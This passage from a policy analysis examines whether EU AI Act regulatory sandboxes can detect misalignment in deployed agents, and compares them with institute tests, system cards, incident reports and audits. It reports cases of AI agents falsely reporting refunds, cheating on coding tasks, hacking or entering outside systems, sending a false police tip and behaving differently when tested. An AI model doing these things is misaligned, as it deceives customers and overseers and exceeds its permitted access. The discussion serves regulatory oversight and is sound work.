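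Confidentiality involves a similar trade-off. Spain promised participants in its sandbox "permanent confidentiality" for business secrets and the information they supply. That makes it safer for companies to tell officials about a deceptive agent, but harder for the officials to warn anyone else. The appliedAI Institute for Europe would require participants to agree before entry that the key findings can be published, and would divide exit reports into public and confidential parts.

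For misalignment findings, the public part could name the model, the behaviour and its rate without naming the firm. Other shops using the same model need to know that it reported refunds it hadn't made, but they have little use for the first shop's name. If only a few firms take part, though, readers might guess which one it was.

### Which firms get in, and where they apply

Spain's sandbox accepted 12 of 44 applications. According to Ahern, innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the score, and officials wanted a varied group so they could learn about many sectors. The systems included tools for credit scoring, facial recognition, age checks and screening job applicants. These are sensible choices for learning how the AI Act applies to high-risk products, but such tools have little opportunity to deceive people or drift from a goal, whereas a telephone system that monitors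 patients has more.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe would favour products for sandboxes that are new, useful and legally uncertain. But legal uncertainty is a poor predictor of how a product behaves. A companion chatbot might raise little doubt about which rules apply, yet be very well suited to studying manipulation. An authority interested in misalignment could add another criterion, such as whether the product carries out long tasks or benefits when users believe something false.

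The Commission's draft rules for EU sandboxes would also have authorities consider whether a project is economically viable. The EDPS warned that authorities may find this complex or even impossible to judge. It would prefer them to consider a trial's objectives and scope when choosing participants, so that they don't admit a firm and then discover that its trial doesn't fit their priorities.

Firms can also choose among countries. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage" and expects developers to exploit differences between national programmes, perhaps favouring authorities with a reputation for an easier process. Marcelin raises the same concern and links it to uneven resources. The AI Act strengthens the incentive because participation in any national sandbox must have the same legal effects across the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

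Suppose one country demands complete tool logs and random access to conversations, while another accepts a monthly summary. The shop would get a document with the same legal standing from either country. If enough firms chose the monthly summary, the stricter country would have few trials to learn from and might relax its terms.

This is a prediction, because too few EU sandboxes have operated to compare them. Ahern also thinks competition could reward efficient and helpful authorities, and a firm puzzled by its own agent might well choose the authority with the best engineers. Still, common minimum rules on logs would remove much of the temptation.

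*Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) proposes joint sandboxes run by several countries, which would leave firms fewer programmes to choose between and let authorities share expertise. The paper acknowledges that few examples exist, and fintech's attempt at cross-border testing isn't encouraging.

### Do regulators have the staff?

Even a candid report is of limited use if nobody at the authority can interpret it. Longo and colleagues warn that shortages of staff, expertise and infrastructure could reduce the quality of guidance and the number of projects an authority can admit. Ahern points out that officials will need to understand the technology as well as safety and fundamental rights, and that firms may have to explain their systems to officials. The appliedAI Institute for Europe doubts that authorities can hire enough people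 in time and recommends bringing in outside experts. These are informed opinions, and none of these works measures how well officials recognise misalignment.

Specialists could have little time for each trial. If two specialists shared 12 six-month trials, each trial would get roughly four weeks of one person's time. Checking the 600 false alarms in the earlier example of a large trial would take 100 hours, more than half of that time.

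Outside researchers could help, and the AI Act asks sandboxes to make it easier for individual researchers and research laboratories to take part. A university group that already studies deceptive models might examine the shop's logs better than a newly hired official, if the terms of the trial give it access.

### How a finding would travel

Suppose the shop reports its agent, and the authority concludes that the underlying model is probably responsible. The finding then has to reach the model's developer, the AI Office and the authorities supervising other products built on the same model.

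The AI Office won't normally supervise the shop's agent itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, it has exclusive powers over a system built on a general-purpose model only when the same company or corporate group made both. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The amended *Article 75* excludes some systems even when one company made both, including systems related to products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and some systems provided by financial institutions. Most of the trials described so far are in health and finance, so national authorities would often supervise similar trials in the EU.

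The national authority can still ask for help with the model. *Article 88* lets market surveillance authorities request that the Commission use its powers over general-purpose models, where this is necessary and proportionate to their work, but sets no deadline for a reply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Digital Omnibus amendments, gives the AI Office four months to say whether it will act, but only on requests about the systems it supervises exclusively, which don't include the shop's agent.

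Other national authorities might hear about the findings much later. National authorities can share lessons through the European AI Board at any time, but the regular channel is an annual report, first due one year after a sandbox opens. A sandbox that opened at the August 2027 deadline would not have a report due until August 2028. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

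*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of policy learning in which what one organisation learns is too weak a signal to change the rules, so intermediate bodies must gather many such lessons and pass them on. In the EU these bodies include the AI Board and the AI Office. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, must also enforce the rules on models and coordinate national authorities, so collecting odd episodes from sandboxes will compete with a lot of other work.

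Links between different kinds of regulator are also incomplete. The EDPS noted that bodies protecting fundamental rights can request documents about high-risk systems, but that the Act doesn't explain when a sandbox authority should consult them. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify this.

The quickest remedy may be to involve the developer from the start. Article 58 lets firms apply jointly with deployers and "other relevant third parties", so the shop could bring in the company that trained its model. The developer could then compare the false refund reports with its training records within days. It might refuse, because an embarrassing finding would affect all its customers. But a developer that monitors its own products for misalignment should value evidence from a setting it can't observe.

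### What the other routes have revealed

Regulators don't have to rely on sandboxes to learn about misalignment. The main alternatives have the following strengths and gaps:

| Source | What it can reveal | A case | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Unauthorised actions and deception under provocation | Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs | Deployers' products and customers |
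| System cards and risk reports | Reward hacking, sycophancy and exceeding instructions | Mythos Preview cheated on 20% of impossible coding tasks when told not to | The developer chooses the tests |
| Incident reports | Loss of control and deception of the developer | Anthropic's account of Claude models entering other organisations' systems | Incidents that nobody notices or that do little harm |
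| Independent audits | Misbehaving internal agents and weak monitoring | METR's review of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face | Access usually depends on the developer |
| AI Office evaluations | Deception, resistance to control and other systemic risks | None published so far | Most finished products |

Government institutes can test models with temptations that ordinary customers would never create, and they have specialists who work on models full-time. The results of these tests don't fully carry over to products, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested.

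System cards contain the most detail, and developers publish some unflattering results, such as Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment. Developers can also monitor far more real use than a sandbox could. A trial with 2,000 interactions a day would need 350 days to collect as many conversations as OpenAI sampled for GPT-5.4. But a regulator that relies on developers' own studies learns only what they decide to measure and release.

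Incident reporting is compulsory, but the laws define incidents narrowly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. The shop's 30 false refund reports would probably fall outside all three laws, as would the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

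California also accepts reports from the public, so a deployer could file one if its agent did something serious enough. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will not begin publishing anonymised summaries until 2027, so it is hard to judge what it has learned from the reports so far.

Any reporting law also depends on someone noticing the incident, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about past incidents, which suggests that formal reports hadn't given it complete information.

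Independent auditors can check whether a developer would notice misaligned behaviour, as Rein and Kaufman did at OpenAI. This is valuable because any behaviour the developer's monitoring misses will probably be left out of its system cards and incident reports too.

The EU's AI Office could eventually combine several of these roles. The AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint outside experts to help, and demand access to the model, including its source code. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation. The Act calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves funding to the ordinary budget process.

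### What only a live sandbox adds

Developers already observe millions of real users, but a sandbox can also connect what the model says to what happens in the deployer's business. For example, OpenAI can see that a model claimed to have run a search when it hadn't, but it normally can't see whether money left a shop's bank account, or whether the customer stopped asking for the money after a false assurance.

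A sandbox also includes the people who are supposed to catch the model's mistakes. A government institute could give a model invented patients and count the symptoms it left out of its notes. The institute would find it much harder to reproduce a doctor whose attention fades over months, or to find out whether the model omits more when that happens.

Perhaps the largest advantage of a sandbox is that the supervisor is there from the start. An incident investigator has to work with whatever records the firm kept, while a sandbox supervisor can insist on a separate payment log before the first customer arrives, keep mentions of the trial out of the model's instructions and measure how often human staff make the same mistakes. None of the other sources in the table routinely offers these options for a deployer's product.

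### Where should scarce experts work?

The case for putting specialists outside sandboxes is strong. A test of one model can help regulators supervise hundreds of products, while a sandbox usually examines one product at a time. Institutes and developers have already documented reward hacking, unauthorised actions and sycophancy, whereas the main published findings from AI sandboxes include no case of misalignment. Sandbox officials also have to help firms reach the market, which leaves them less time to investigate behaviour that may never harm anyone.

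The first argument for sandboxes is that many will exist anyway. EU countries must have one running by August 2027 and will have to staff it whatever they think of its value, so their choice is how much specialist time to add. Regulators of banks and hospitals also have to make decisions about specific products, and they can't learn from a good system card whether a particular shop's agent lies to its customers. Officials who have traced a false refund report through real logs should also be better at judging the next firm's explanation.

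On the present evidence, most specialists in model behaviour should work at the institutes and the AI Office, where each finding applies to more products. A few should be available to join sandbox trials of agents that move money, work for days on one task or talk to the same vulnerable person for months. In a group like Spain's, ordinary supervision could be enough for the age-verification tool, and the specialist's four weeks would be more useful on the telephone system that monitors patients.
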